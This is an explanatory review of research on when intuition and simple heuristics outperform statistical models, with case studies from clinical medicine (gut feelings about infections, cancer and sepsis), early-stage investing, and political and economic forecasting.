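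A heuristic's success would support gut feelings if people applied the heuristic consistently and in the right situations. A little direct evidence suggests that less thinking helps experienced people. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite experiments in which expert golfers, but not beginners, putted better when they had only three seconds, and experienced handball players made better decisions with less time. These are practised skills with immediate feedback, so the results are weak evidence about decisions on investments or epidemics.

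A feeling that follows a good heuristic may still contain no residual information. If a doctor's feeling about chest pain comes from applying take-the-best to three facts in the patient's record, it might beat an overfitted model that uses fifty facts from the same record. But the hospital could get the same benefit by replacing the model with the rule.

### Knowing which rule fits

Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a rule *ecologically rational* if it suits the structure of the environment where it is used, and they do not claim that heuristics always win. Counting cues, for example, tends to beat regression when outcomes are hard to predict, the cues overlap, and there are no more than ten cases per cue. Katsikopoulos and colleagues add an *unstable-world principle*: simple rules do best where the future may differ from the past in unpredictable ways, and complex models do best in stable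 settings such as chess.

The decision-maker still has to recognise which kind of situation this is, and under deep uncertainty that may be as hard as the original decision. Even 1/N leaves a choice open. Collins asks whether someone with two bonds and three stocks should divide the money into five parts or two.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, find that equal weights are the best way to combine forecasts exactly when each forecast's errors overlap to the same extent with the errors of the whole set. This was nearly true of their one-month forecasts of American share returns, but optimised weights did better at one and two years. Checking the condition requires a record of past errors, which a new market does not have.

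*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal about people or machines that are unsure how reliable their own evidence is. Each extra cue teaches them something about the world but also commits them more firmly to a view of their own reliability, which Bogdan counts as a drawback. If the uncertainty is great enough, the drawback outweighs the benefit after a few good cues, and it is best to stop. Under a further condition, the resulting strategy is identical to take-the-best.

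The theory depends on counting the commitment as a loss, because in ordinary decision theory free information never makes a well-calibrated person's choices worse on average. The exact match with take-the-best may be rare, because in a simplified version of the theory, stopping after exactly one cue was best in only 40 of 1,875 settings. Bogdan tested a prediction of the theory on seven language models and found that longer reasoning reduced their accuracy on deeply uncertain questions by about 17 percentage points. The effect was clear in the mid-range models, weaker in the two most advanced, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. This is evidence about language models, and nobody has yet shown that human gut feelings work the same way.

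### Other ways to control variance

A heuristic reduces variance by ignoring information, but a statistician can also reduce it by giving uncertain information less weight, which is called *regularisation*. With eight days of each kind of weather, the café owner's two methods both had an error of 18. If she instead moves each separate average halfway towards the overall one, the squared bias is 0.25 and the variance 1.25, so the total error falls to 17.5. The flu model that beat the recency heuristic also used regularisation, and kept only about 14 of 100 search terms in a typical week.

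A model also has less to estimate from the few cases at hand if it has already learned from thousands of other data sets how sales or epidemics usually behave. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, who defend the recency heuristic, accept in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022) that such models might outperform simple rules even in rapidly changing conditions.

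They also point out that a rule with no parameters to estimate cannot overfit, and that no amount of regularisation protects a model from a shock unlike anything in its data. Google's engineers had narrowed 50 million search queries to 45 variables, and their model still missed the swine flu outbreak. The recency heuristic did not predict the outbreak either. Its forecasts recovered quickly because a new official figure arrived every week, whereas a founder who enters a new market may wait years for her first feedback.

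## Clinicians' gut feelings about patients

Feedback comes much sooner in medicine than in a new market. Hospital records usually show within days or weeks whether a feverish child was seriously ill, so researchers can ask doctors to write down their gut feelings during the consultation and check later which ones were right. These notes also include false alarms, which rarely appear in the stories doctors remember.

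### What "something is wrong" means

A doctor's feeling that something is wrong doesn't name a condition that another doctor can check, as a diagnosis does, and it can even conflict with the diagnosis. In a Belgian study, a doctor examined a five-year-old who was drowsy and didn't laugh but had a normal temperature. The doctor made a working diagnosis of a stomach virus and a cold but also noted a feeling that something was wrong. The child was later admitted to hospital with a bacterial infection of the lymph vessels.

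In *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012), Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues asked doctors for two separate judgements. A *clinical impression* was the view that an illness was serious, based on the history, observation and examination. A *gut feeling* was an intuitive feeling that something was wrong, even if the doctor was unsure why.

Many gut feelings seem to start from knowing what is normal for a patient. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 12 articles and four online sources. GPs often felt at first that a patient was unwell, without suspecting cancer in particular. They noticed changes in how patients sat or spoke, and one described patients who had turned "a magnolia colour". A doctor who has never met the patient cannot compare how they seem now with how they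 usually are, and a risk score calculated from coded records will usually not include that comparison.

Nurses' worry has a similar role on hospital wards. According to *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025), early warning systems often include it as a reason to call for help when other signs look normal, although it is not always clear what counts as worry.

### Serious infections in children

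Van den Bruel and colleagues analysed 3,890 visits by children and teenagers to GPs and community paediatricians in Flanders in 2004. The patients had been ill for at most five days. Doctors recorded both judgements at the end of the consultation, before they had any further test results. Only 21 children had a serious infection, defined as one that tests confirmed and that kept the child in hospital for at least 24 hours, such as pneumonia or a kidney infection.

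| Children | Gut feeling | Serious infection | No serious infection | Share with serious infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | 13 | 107 | 11% |
| All | No | 8 | 3,762 | 0.2% |
| Doctor's impression: not serious | Yes | 2 | 44 | 4% |
| Doctor's impression: not serious | No | 4 | 3,319 | 0.1% |

The 3,369 children whom doctors had judged not to be seriously ill provide the best test of what the gut feeling added. The chance of a serious infection was 0.2% among these children overall, and about 4% among those whose doctor had a gut feeling. The feeling's *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which it multiplied the odds of serious infection, was 25.5. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 7.9 to 82. If the doctors had acted on every such feeling, they might have caught two of the six serious infections they missed, but they would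 also have raised 44 false alarms.

The interval is wide because the result depends on two children. If one of them had not worried the doctor, the likelihood ratio would have been about half as large. The study also compared the gut feeling with the same doctor's yes-or-no impression, not with a formula. A doctor who thought a serious illness possible but unlikely might have answered "no" when asked for an impression and "yes" or "unsure" when asked about a gut feeling, and the study counted "unsure" as a gut feeling. A single rating from 0 to 100 might have captured much of the same information.

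When a parent was concerned that this illness was different from earlier ones, the odds that the doctor had a gut feeling were about 36 times higher (confidence interval 12 to 107). Convulsions, weight loss and fast breathing also made a gut feeling more likely, while temperature made no clear difference. A statistical model could use most of these facts, including the parent's concern, if somebody recorded them. But the recorded features explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings, so the doctors may have been reacting to other things as well.

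Two other studies of children were less favourable to gut feelings. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections at 244 general practices in England. Clinicians who felt that something was wrong prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors, the feeling was not clearly related to whether a child came back to the practice.

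The adjustment may explain much of the difference from the Belgian result. The English clinicians' feelings were related to signs they had also recorded, such as wheezing, pallor and crackling sounds in the chest. If the feeling only reflected those signs, it would add no information after the adjustment. A return visit is also a much milder outcome than a confirmed infection in hospital. Treatment may also have hidden some cases in which the feeling was right, because a child who recovers on antibiotics has no reason to come back.

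In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study of feverish children in an emergency department, clinicians' feeling that a child was seriously ill was of limited value, especially when it came from doctors still training as paediatricians. Parents' concern also helped little, perhaps because most parents who take a feverish child to hospital are already worried. Clinicians' sense of reassurance was more useful, as it predicted that a child had no serious bacterial infection.

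In Belgium, the odds that a doctor reported a gut feeling separate from the clinical impression fell by about 5% with each extra year since graduation, and experienced doctors' feelings were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that doctors gradually learn to recognize the cues consciously and include them in their ordinary assessment. Limited feedback may be another reason. There were only 21 serious infections in 3,890 visits, so a GP sees thousands of children who recover and very few who are in danger. This teaches GPs what is normal but gives them little practice in telling one kind of danger from another.

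### Cancer in general practice

Friedemann Smith and colleagues combined four studies that compared cancer diagnoses in patients with and without a recorded gut feeling.

| Patients | Cancer, GP had a gut feeling | Cancer, no gut feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, general practice | 8 of 256 (3.1%) | 22 of 4,262 (0.5%) |
| Six European countries, abdominal symptoms | 64 of 1,097 (5.8%) | 65 of 5,167 (1.3%) |
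| Norway, general practice | 58 of 1,515 (3.8%) | 24 of 3,854 (0.6%) |
| Denmark, already referred with vague symptoms | 69 of 287 (24%) | 138 of 982 (14%) |

Across the four studies, the odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.24 times higher when the GP had a gut feeling (interval 2.26 to 7.94). The results varied considerably, but almost all of the variation came from patients who had already been referred. Without them, the figure rises to 5.43 (4.15 to 7.09). Gut feelings probably distinguish less well between patients whose doctors were all worried enough to refer them.

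In the other three studies, more than 95% of the patients GPs had a gut feeling about were not diagnosed with cancer. GPs also had no gut feeling about 111 of the 241 patients who were diagnosed with it. A GP should therefore not ignore a worrying symptom just because they have no bad feeling about the patient.

A later Spanish study, *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, had similar results. Its 155 GPs used a standard questionnaire for 1,487 patients. They felt reassured in 75% of consultations and alarmed in 22%. They had felt alarmed about 59% of the patients who were diagnosed with cancer within two months, so patients who alarmed their GP were about five times as likely to be diagnosed in that time as the rest.

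Worried doctors order more tests, and people who have more tests receive more diagnoses. In the Norwegian study, GPs investigated 89.5% of the patients who gave them a gut feeling and 30.6% of the others. If cancer had been equally common in both groups and only an investigation could find it, GPs would have found it 2.9 times as often in the patients who worried them. They found it about six times as often, so the higher rate of testing probably explains only part of the difference. Testing would explain more if worried GPs also ordered more thorough tests.

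A more serious problem is that the combined figures are not adjusted for symptoms. GPs' gut feelings often followed unexplained weight loss, which guidelines already list as a warning sign. In some of the studies, researchers also asked about "suspicion" of cancer, which a GP may have reached by conscious reasoning. Friedemann Smith and colleagues note that weight loss alone raises the odds of lung cancer by a factor of 4.3, about as much as a gut feeling raises the odds of cancer in general. The studies show that gut feelings about cancer are informative, but not that they would improve a risk score that already includes such symptoms.

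GPs' experience seems to matter more with cancer than it did with children's infections. In a Dutch study that the review describes, GPs with more than 15 years' experience referred patients on a gut feeling, and 43% of those patients were diagnosed with cancer within three months, compared with 26% for less experienced GPs. Experienced GPs may have better intuition, or they may refer only when the feeling is very strong, which would make them right more often but could also mean they miss more cancers. The two percentages do not show how many cancers each group missed.

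Routine medical records are a poor substitute for such studies because doctors choose which feelings to write down. Friedemann Smith, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *GPs’ use of gut feelings when assessing cancer risk*, observe that a gut feeling does not count as a legitimate reason for a cancer referral. Some GPs in the 2020 review left their feelings out of referral letters or chose tests that did not need a specialist's approval. Others recalled specialists rejecting referrals of patients who turned out to have cancer, though such memories are also selective.

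### Emergency physicians against scores and machine learning

Emergency physicians have done better than formulas at recognizing sepsis. *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (Knack et al., 2024) covered 2,484 encounters with critically ill patients at an urban teaching hospital, excluding injuries and cases with an obvious diagnosis. Fifteen minutes after each patient arrived, one of 59 senior physicians rated their suspicion of sepsis on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the patients, 275 (11%) left hospital with a diagnosis of sepsis.

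The researchers compared these ratings with four standard scores and a machine-learning model, using the data available at the same time. They measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | AUC at 15 minutes | 95% interval |
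|---|---|---|
| Physician's overall impression | 0.90 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| Machine-learning model | 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| qSOFA score | 0.67 | 0.64 to 0.71 |
| SIRS criteria | 0.67 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| SOFA score | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.70 |
| Modified Early Warning Score | 0.66 | 0.64 to 0.69 |

The results were much the same with the data available after an hour. Since the physicians were more accurate than the model, they must have had information it lacked or made better use of the same facts. But much of their lead over the standard scores arose because those scores were weak, and a model built for the task closed about three-quarters of the gap.

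Using the discharge diagnosis as the outcome may have favoured the physicians. Doctors write that diagnosis, and an emergency physician who suspects sepsis will treat the patient for it and tell colleagues, so a doubtful case may keep the label. An overall impression also includes more than a gut feeling, because after 15 minutes a physician may know that the patient has had a cough and a fever for three days, and can reason about it consciously.

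Developers of medical decision aids seldom check whether the aids improve on a doctor's judgement. Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017), in *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment*, reviewed 18 years of research articles in a leading emergency medicine journal and found 171 studies of aids, which ranged from single tests to elaborate scoring systems. Of the 131 studies that collected new data, and so could have asked physicians for their own view, only 15 did. Schriger and colleagues also found six comparisons published elsewhere. The aid outperformed the physicians in two of the 21 comparisons.

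This differs sharply from the studies that followed Meehl, where formulas usually did at least as well as experts and often better. A score that failed to beat physicians may still have tied with them, and ties were common in both sets of studies. The tasks also differ, because emergency physicians often find out within hours what was wrong with a patient, while a parole board or an admissions committee waits months or years to learn the outcome. Many emergency scores also use only a few inputs so staff can calculate them quickly. And 21 comparisons from such a large literature may not be typical. Even so, the result agrees with the review by Sanders and colleagues, which found that diagnostic rules were rarely better than doctors' judgement.

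### Worry as an input to a model

Some medical formulas include a doctor's judgement. The Wells score for a blood clot in the lung, for example, adds points if the doctor thinks a clot is the most likely diagnosis. In a study of 7,940 emergency patients, included in a review by Sanders and colleagues, the score identified 68% of clots and correctly ruled out a clot in 72% of the other patients. Doctors' own estimates identified 69% of clots and correctly ruled one out in 70% of the other patients. These similar results are less surprising given that the score includes the doctor's opinion.

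Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for children in general practice that includes the clinician's gut feeling as a criterion. Under the rule, a serious infection is unlikely if the clinician has no gut feeling that something is wrong and the child is not short of breath, has a temperature of no more than 39.5°C and, if aged one to two and a half, does not have diarrhoea. The rule has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%. If five of 1,000 children had a serious infection, it would flag about 134 children and usually miss none of the five. It is therefore much better for ruling out a serious infection than for deciding whom to send to hospital.

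These rules depend on somebody stating a judgement. The *CONCERN Early Warning System*, which researchers at Columbia University and other institutions developed for American hospitals, infers nurses' worry from what they do. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains the reasoning behind it. Nurses once put coloured paper in the front of a chart or circled a worrying value in red. They now type comments into electronic records, where colleagues rarely read them. CONCERN looks for similar signals in the electronic record:

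1. A nurse notices something slight, such as a paler face or mild confusion, and starts to check the patient more often.
2. The record system stores the time of each observation and comment.
3. A machine-learning model uses the frequency and timing of these entries to estimate the patient's risk.
4. Every hour, the system shows doctors and nurses an updated risk level of green, yellow or red.

An extra blood pressure reading at three in the morning can be informative even if it is normal. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* lists a related model that uses only the times of entries.

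The developers tested CONCERN in a randomised trial, published in 2025, that covered about 60,000 hospital stays. They assigned 74 units in two health systems either to use it or to continue with usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the CONCERN units, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. According to Liu's JournalFeed summary, the adjusted risk of death at any given moment was 36% lower (confidence interval 22% to 47%). Stays in the CONCERN units were also about 11% shorter.

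Unplanned transfers to intensive care were about 25% more common with CONCERN. One would expect this increase if staff acted earlier on nurses' concerns, but the extra transfers also take up scarce intensive care beds. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* says that the system detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods.

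A fall of about a third in deaths is large for a system that only displays information. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (2026), an overview of earlier reviews, found limited and inconsistent evidence that ordinary early warning scores improve patients' outcomes. CONCERN may do better because it uses information that those scores lack, but an effect this large is also a reason to repeat the trial elsewhere. Columbia University also lists a study, conducted by a team that included the project's two leaders, in which documentation patterns predicted deterioration in data from 208 American hospitals. This supports the predictions but does not show that acting on them saves lives.

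The trial tested the whole system against usual care, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from nurses' intuition. A nurse may check a patient more often because a doctor ordered it, because a protocol requires it after an abnormal reading, or for a reason she could easily explain. The frequency of checks might also become a weaker signal if a hospital changed its documentation rules or replaced nurses' rounds with automatic monitors, and the model would then need retraining.

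*Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026) tests more directly whether staff know something that a risk score misses. The researchers trained a model on short messages between hospital staff and compared it with the Epic Deterioration Index, a widely used risk score. The model predicted deterioration modestly well from the messages alone. But its predictions correlated only moderately with the index's, and combining the two worked better than using either alone.

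The researchers take this as a sign that clinical intuition matters. The messages contained useful information that the index had missed, but some of it may have been fact rather than intuition. A nurse who writes that a patient is short of breath and has not responded to treatment is reporting what she has seen, and a hospital could add both facts to its score.

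## Investors' gut feelings about new companies

Early-stage investors include *business angels*, who invest their own money, and *venture capital* (VC) firms, which mostly invest other people's. They often decide whether to invest before a company has a finished product, customers or reliable figures, so there is little data for a statistical model to use. If intuition helps most where models are weakest, it should help these investors. But they may wait years to find out whether a company succeeds, whereas doctors often learn within days whether a worrying patient was seriously ill. Slow and incomplete feedback makes early-stage investing a wicked environment, in which people may learn the wrong lessons.

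### Rare successes and luck

Most of the profit comes from a few companies. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) reports what 89 of a small Chicago VC firm's investments were worth at the end of 2022. Sixty-three of the companies had raised less than $10 million, and at least half of those were worth no more to the firm than it had paid. But one of the 63 had been sold, returning almost 70 times the firm's investment. If the firm had invested the same amount in each company, that one would account for about a quarter of the total value of the 89 investments.

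Suppose each new company has a 1% chance of returning 50 times the investment, and the others return 30% of it on average. Someone who invests at random will lose about 20% on average. An investor whose intuition raises the chance of a big success to 2% will gain about 29% on average, although 98% of the companies she picks will still not be big successes. The share of good choices is therefore a poor measure of an investor's intuition.

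It is also hard to tell whether she has this ability. If she backs ten companies, she has an 18% chance of at least one big success, compared with 10% for someone who invests at random. If 1,000 people each back ten companies at random, about 96 of them will have at least one big success, and those 96 will on average make more than five times their money.

Successful investors may sincerely believe in their intuition. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the management researcher Laura Huang describes an angel investor who bought his house in Malibu with the profits from one investment. He says that he can sometimes tell within five to ten seconds of meeting someone whether he will invest. He may have a rare talent, but we would expect to hear stories like his even if no investor had such a talent.

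In *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, Jackson and Strebulaev (2026) examined more than 100,000 people at American VC firms. Fewer than 40% of those who had made any investments were ever credited with a successful one, and 5% of the investors generated 90% of the profits. Skill could produce this pattern, but so could luck, because when a few investments are hugely successful, the investors who happened to make them generate most of the profits.

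### What angels mean by gut feel

The best-known evidence for investors' intuition comes from Huang and Pearce's *Managing the Unknowable* (2015), which includes an exploratory study of how angel investors decide, a field experiment, and a test that followed companies for four years. They explain in an article for LSE that they focused on experienced angels who typically put $10,000 to $20,000 into a company seeking between $250,000 and $2 million.

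These angels expected to lose money on most of their investments. They wanted "home runs" that would return at least ten times the stake, and recognition for spotting them early. One looked for "something so ridiculous it could actually work".

The angels used "gut feel" to mean a mixture of thought and feeling, mainly about the entrepreneur. They also analysed the product and its potential market, but gave more weight to their impression of the entrepreneur. Huang and Pearce suggest that the angels distrusted business plans because they knew how much wishful thinking went into them. This is a good reason to give the plans little weight. A sales forecast for a product that nobody has yet bought is a guess, and an investor loses little by ignoring it. But that doesn't make an impression of the entrepreneur any more reliable.

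Huang (2018), in *The Role of Investor Gut Feel in Managing Complexity and Extreme Risk*, argues that investors' gut feel is an elaborate process rather than a rapid, unconscious impulse. Some investors research a company for months before they have the feeling. *Is 'Gut Feel' a Good Reason to Invest in a Startup?* (2018) describes two types among the investors she studied. "Checklist" investors look for things they can control, while "syncopated" investors treat the company as an adventure they have chosen to join. Much of this is deliberate reasoning, so when an investor's gut feel succeeds, that isn't necessarily evidence that quick intuition works.

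According to Huang, gut feel emboldens investors to take risks they would otherwise avoid, because it turns a list of dangers into a compelling story. This courage could be useful even if the feeling contained no information about the company, since people have to invest to own part of a big success. But if the average new company loses money for its investors, courage without any ability to choose between companies will only make them lose more.

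Huang restated her view in a 2025 book. In an excerpt, *Trusting Your Gut Feel*, she calls intuition the process and gut feel its outcome. She writes that investors who trusted the final feeling, rather than a passing thought along the way, found that it "doesn't lie". She limits this claim to complex and chaotic decisions, but it is still hard to test, because investors whose investments fail can always conclude that they acted on a passing thought.

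The book also draws on interviews with successful people, all of whom mentioned gut feel. Some said it had led them badly astray. We would need to know how often people who failed had also trusted their gut feelings.

### Predicting home runs from a video

Huang and Pearce avoid this problem in their third study, which began before anyone knew which companies would succeed. They showed recorded pitches from three leading American technology competitions to a separate group of angels and asked the angels whether they would invest. Four years later, they checked which companies had gone public, found a buyer or returned at least ten times the original investment. The angels' gut feelings about the entrepreneurs predicted which companies did so. In her interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Huang adds that gut feel did not help identify which companies would bring an ordinary return.

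This is evidence that the angels noticed something, and they could not have caused the successes, because they only watched videos. But extraordinary successes are rare, so a result that appears only for them may depend on a handful of companies. Some of the successes may also not have been extraordinary, since a struggling company can be sold at a low price. The test did not compare the angels with a formula that used facts about the founders, such as whether they had started a company before. The angels may have been responding to facts that a formula could use just as well.

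### Founders, products and markets

Jang and Kaplan's Chicago firm considered 8,815 companies between 2015 and 2021. It analysed 366 of them in depth, scored each on its team, market, product and prospects for a later sale or funding round, and invested in 114. The table shows the venture capital that companies in the Midwest, its home region, had raised by March 2024.

| Venture capital raised | Rejected without scoring | Scored, then rejected | Scored and backed |
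|---|---|---|---|
| At least $1 million | 24% | 61% | 88% |
| At least $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| At least $25 million | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| At least $50 million | 1% | 2% | 4% |

The firm could evidently tell better companies from worse ones, though two-thirds of those it backed never raised $10 million. Its team score helped to predict which companies would raise $1 million. But when Jang and Kaplan controlled for the other scores and the type of company, the team score did not predict which companies would raise $10 million or more. The product score did, and it also predicted which companies would fail.

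This is almost the reverse of Huang and Pearce's result, in which impressions of the entrepreneur predicted only the biggest successes. The two studies' measures differed somewhat, since the firm's team score added up points for items such as the founders' experience, skills and passion, while Huang and Pearce asked for an overall feeling. Even so, the Chicago result is a reason to doubt that judging the founder is the key to finding the biggest successes.

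Companies with high scores for both product and market were nearly twice as likely as others to raise $10 million and about three times as likely to raise $25 million. They also did better than the companies the firm had chosen. Like Einhorn's doctors, the firm seems to have recorded useful information and then weighed it badly. But this rule may do less well with new companies. Jang and Kaplan found it after the outcomes were known and tried several other combinations, and fewer than 30 of the scored companies had raised $25 million.

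Other researchers defend investors' interest in founders. *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* describes an experiment that randomly varied which facts investors saw about companies. The average investor responded strongly to information about the founding team, but not to a company's progress so far or to who else was investing. The researchers argue that choosing companies by their teams is rational, which could be true even if investors give teams too much weight.

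### Algorithms against investors

In *It's a Peoples Game, Isn't It?!*, Blohm, Antretter and colleagues (2020) compared 255 angel investors on a European investment platform with a machine-learning algorithm. The angels had invested in 51 of the 623 companies presented on the platform. The algorithm learned from the other 572 to predict whether a company would survive. It then picked imaginary portfolios from the 51, choosing the companies with the lowest predicted risk of failure.

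| Investor | Average annual return |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | 7.3% |
| All angels | 2.6% |
| Less experienced angels | 0.3% |
| More experienced angels | 5.2% |
| More experienced, high on three biases | 2.9% |
| More experienced, low on three biases | 22.8% |

Blohm and colleagues inferred the three biases from each angel's portfolio. They counted investing close to home as local bias, unusually large bets as overconfidence, and a preference for more mature companies as loss aversion. They conclude that experienced angels can beat the algorithm if they suppress their biases, and suggest that intuition may be the reason.

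The comparison does not show that the algorithm could have replaced the angels, because it chose only among companies that angels had already picked. The algorithm also had the unfair advantage of learning which companies had survived until the study ended in June 2018, which an angel investing in 2015 could not know.

The 22.8% figure is no more reliable. If the three biases were unrelated, only about 16 experienced angels would be low on all three. Their portfolios would also overlap, because all the angels had invested in the same 51 companies. An angel who made one unusually large bet and lost would look overconfident even if the bet had been sensible. The returns were calculated largely from estimated valuations, and nobody asked the angels which decisions they had based on gut feeling.

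A larger study by Diag Davenport, then a doctoral student in behavioural science, is less favourable to investors. It covered more than 16,000 new companies that had attracted over $9 billion. Its main result, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022), is that about half of the investments were predictably bad, meaning that an algorithm expected them to return less than readily available alternatives. These investments lowered investors' returns by ten percentage points. Davenport found some evidence that investors relied too much on founders' backgrounds. According to LeCompte, in *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?*, the algorithm was trained on data from 2009 to 2013 and made predictions for 2014 to 2016, so unlike Blohm and colleagues' algorithm, it did not use information from the future.

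Jang and Kaplan object that later information may have entered Davenport's data in another way. His source, the database PitchBook, describes companies as they are now, not as investors saw them at the time. If a company fills in its profile after succeeding, for example, an algorithm could mistake a result of success for an early sign of it.

Davenport says in Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* that many investors have a different objection. They insist that one has to "see the passion in the eyes of the founder" and that no algorithm could detect this. He considers this overconfidence. His results suggest that many investors would have done better to avoid companies the algorithm rated badly, but they do not rule out that investors learn something from meeting the founder.

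### Judges who read about a company

Business-plan competitions provide a cleaner test because judges score every entrant, including those who lose. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone studied a competition in Nigeria and found that judges' scores were unrelated to businesses' survival, employment, sales or profits three years later.

Machine learning did not do much better. A few facts, such as an entrepreneur's age, gender, ability and industry, helped somewhat with prediction, but complex models were not noticeably better than simple ones. The World Bank reports that an entrepreneur's score on the Raven test, a set of reasoning puzzles, often predicted average performance as well as the models did. All the methods predicted poorly. The judges scored only entrants who had got as far as submitting a business plan, which probably made the remaining differences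 harder to see. Because they were scoring plans, the result is weak evidence about feelings that come from meeting a founder.

Experts did better in *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, in which Scott, Shu and Lubynsky asked 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives to evaluate 537 young companies from short written summaries. The experts' ratings helped predict success even after accounting for the facts the researchers had listed from the summaries. This comes close to a test of residual information, although the experts may simply have drawn more from the text than the researchers' list included.

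The experts could do this only for companies in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices. Perhaps someone who knows the technology can judge whether a device is likely to work, while customers' tastes are harder to predict. If so, the experts' judgement was useful where they had learned which cues reliably go with which outcomes in their fields, and not simply where uncertainty was greatest.

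### Shared preferences and the effects of funding

An investor's feeling can also predict success by helping to cause it. In *Trusting Your Gut Feel*, Huang writes that investors never learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently. She also describes how they mentor founders, introduce them to useful people and provide resources, and she believes this help can make a choice the right one. If so, a founder whom nobody had a good feeling about might have done equally well with the same help.

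The Chicago firm's results are less open to this explanation. Its first investment in each company averaged only $110,000, it did little to help run the companies, and many of those it rejected found money elsewhere. In the study by Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, the experts did not share their ratings with the entrepreneurs, so the ratings could not have helped or discouraged them.

Investors who don't fund a company may still share the tastes of those who do. If most investors prefer confident founders from famous universities, those founders will raise more money, some of their companies will grow because of it, and anyone with the same preference will seem to have good intuition. The problem is especially serious in studies that measure success by the amount a company raises.

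Investors' gut preferences may be partly right. *Venture Capital (Mis)Allocation in the Age of AI* (2022), a study of French companies, found that VC firms backed some companies that were predictably poor and passed over others that were predictably good. The firms favoured founders with features more common among the most successful entrepreneurs. Suppose that 40 of the 100 best companies have a founder from an elite university, compared with 990 of the 9,900 others. Such a founder is then about six times as likely as another to build one of the best companies, but the chance is still only 4%. An investor who thinks of famous successes will easily overestimate that chance.

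Investors may also favour people who resemble themselves. In her interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Huang asks whether gut feel might be a cover for bias. An investor who cannot explain why she likes a founder cannot rule out such bias.

### Intuition in company strategy

Managers who set a company's strategy also face unfamiliar decisions and slow feedback. Naresh Khatri and Alvin Ng surveyed senior managers in the American computer, banking and utility industries for *The Role of Intuition in Strategic Decision Making* (2000). Companies whose managers relied more on intuition performed better in an unstable industry and worse in a stable one.

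This fits the idea that intuition helps when models fail, but it is surprising if good intuition requires stable cues. The survey is weak evidence because it relied on managers' own reports. A manager whose company is growing quickly may remember a lucky decision as a good intuition, and lucky decisions are probably more common in a fast-changing industry.

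## Human judgement in forecasting world events, the economy and the weather

Managers seldom write down what they expect before they act, so their intuitions are hard to check. Professional forecasters record their predictions, often as probabilities, so researchers can compare them with a model's. Political forecasters may wait years for an outcome and have had few good models. Economic forecasters get new figures every month or quarter, though statisticians often revise them. Weather forecasters find out within hours or days whether they were right, and they have excellent models. Such quick feedback should give weather forecasters the best intuitions of the three groups, but intuition can add the least to their forecasts because their models are already so good.

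### Tetlock's political experts

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Philip Tetlock was struck by how sharply respected analysts disagreed about the cold war. Tetlock began asking people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to assign probabilities to future events. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the results of more than 82,000 forecasts by 284 experts. A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same.

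On average, the experts in Tetlock's study did little better than someone who assigned every possible outcome the same probability. They did worse than simple rules that projected recent trends, and they were about as accurate outside their specialties as within them. Tetlock called experts who explained most events by one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them "foxes". Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, who did worst on long-range questions about their own subjects, where they were also very confident.

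Tetlock's own figures suggest that long-range political forecasting has some validity, although Kahneman and Klein concluded from this work that it has practically none. By one measure, even the best human forecasters captured no more than about 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the most sophisticated statistical models captured 47%, so the experts missed some predictable patterns. But many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, such as government spending, and models that extrapolate them are little help in predicting sudden events such as revolutions.

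Tetlock and colleagues later checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), they report that specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. A nuclear programme takes years and leaves evidence that a specialist can learn to recognise. Expertise therefore seems to improve at least some kinds of long-range political forecast.

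### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team called the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers to answer about 500 questions, such as whether any country would announce by a given date that it was leaving the euro. Most questions closed within a year. Each year the researchers selected the most accurate 2% of the volunteers, called them *superforecasters* and grouped them into teams.

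About 70% of the superforecasters stayed in the top group from one year to the next, which would be very unlikely if they had just been lucky. Their success doesn't contradict Tetlock's earlier results, because they forecast months ahead rather than years. They also got a numerical score whenever a question closed, which is much clearer feedback than a political commentator normally receives.

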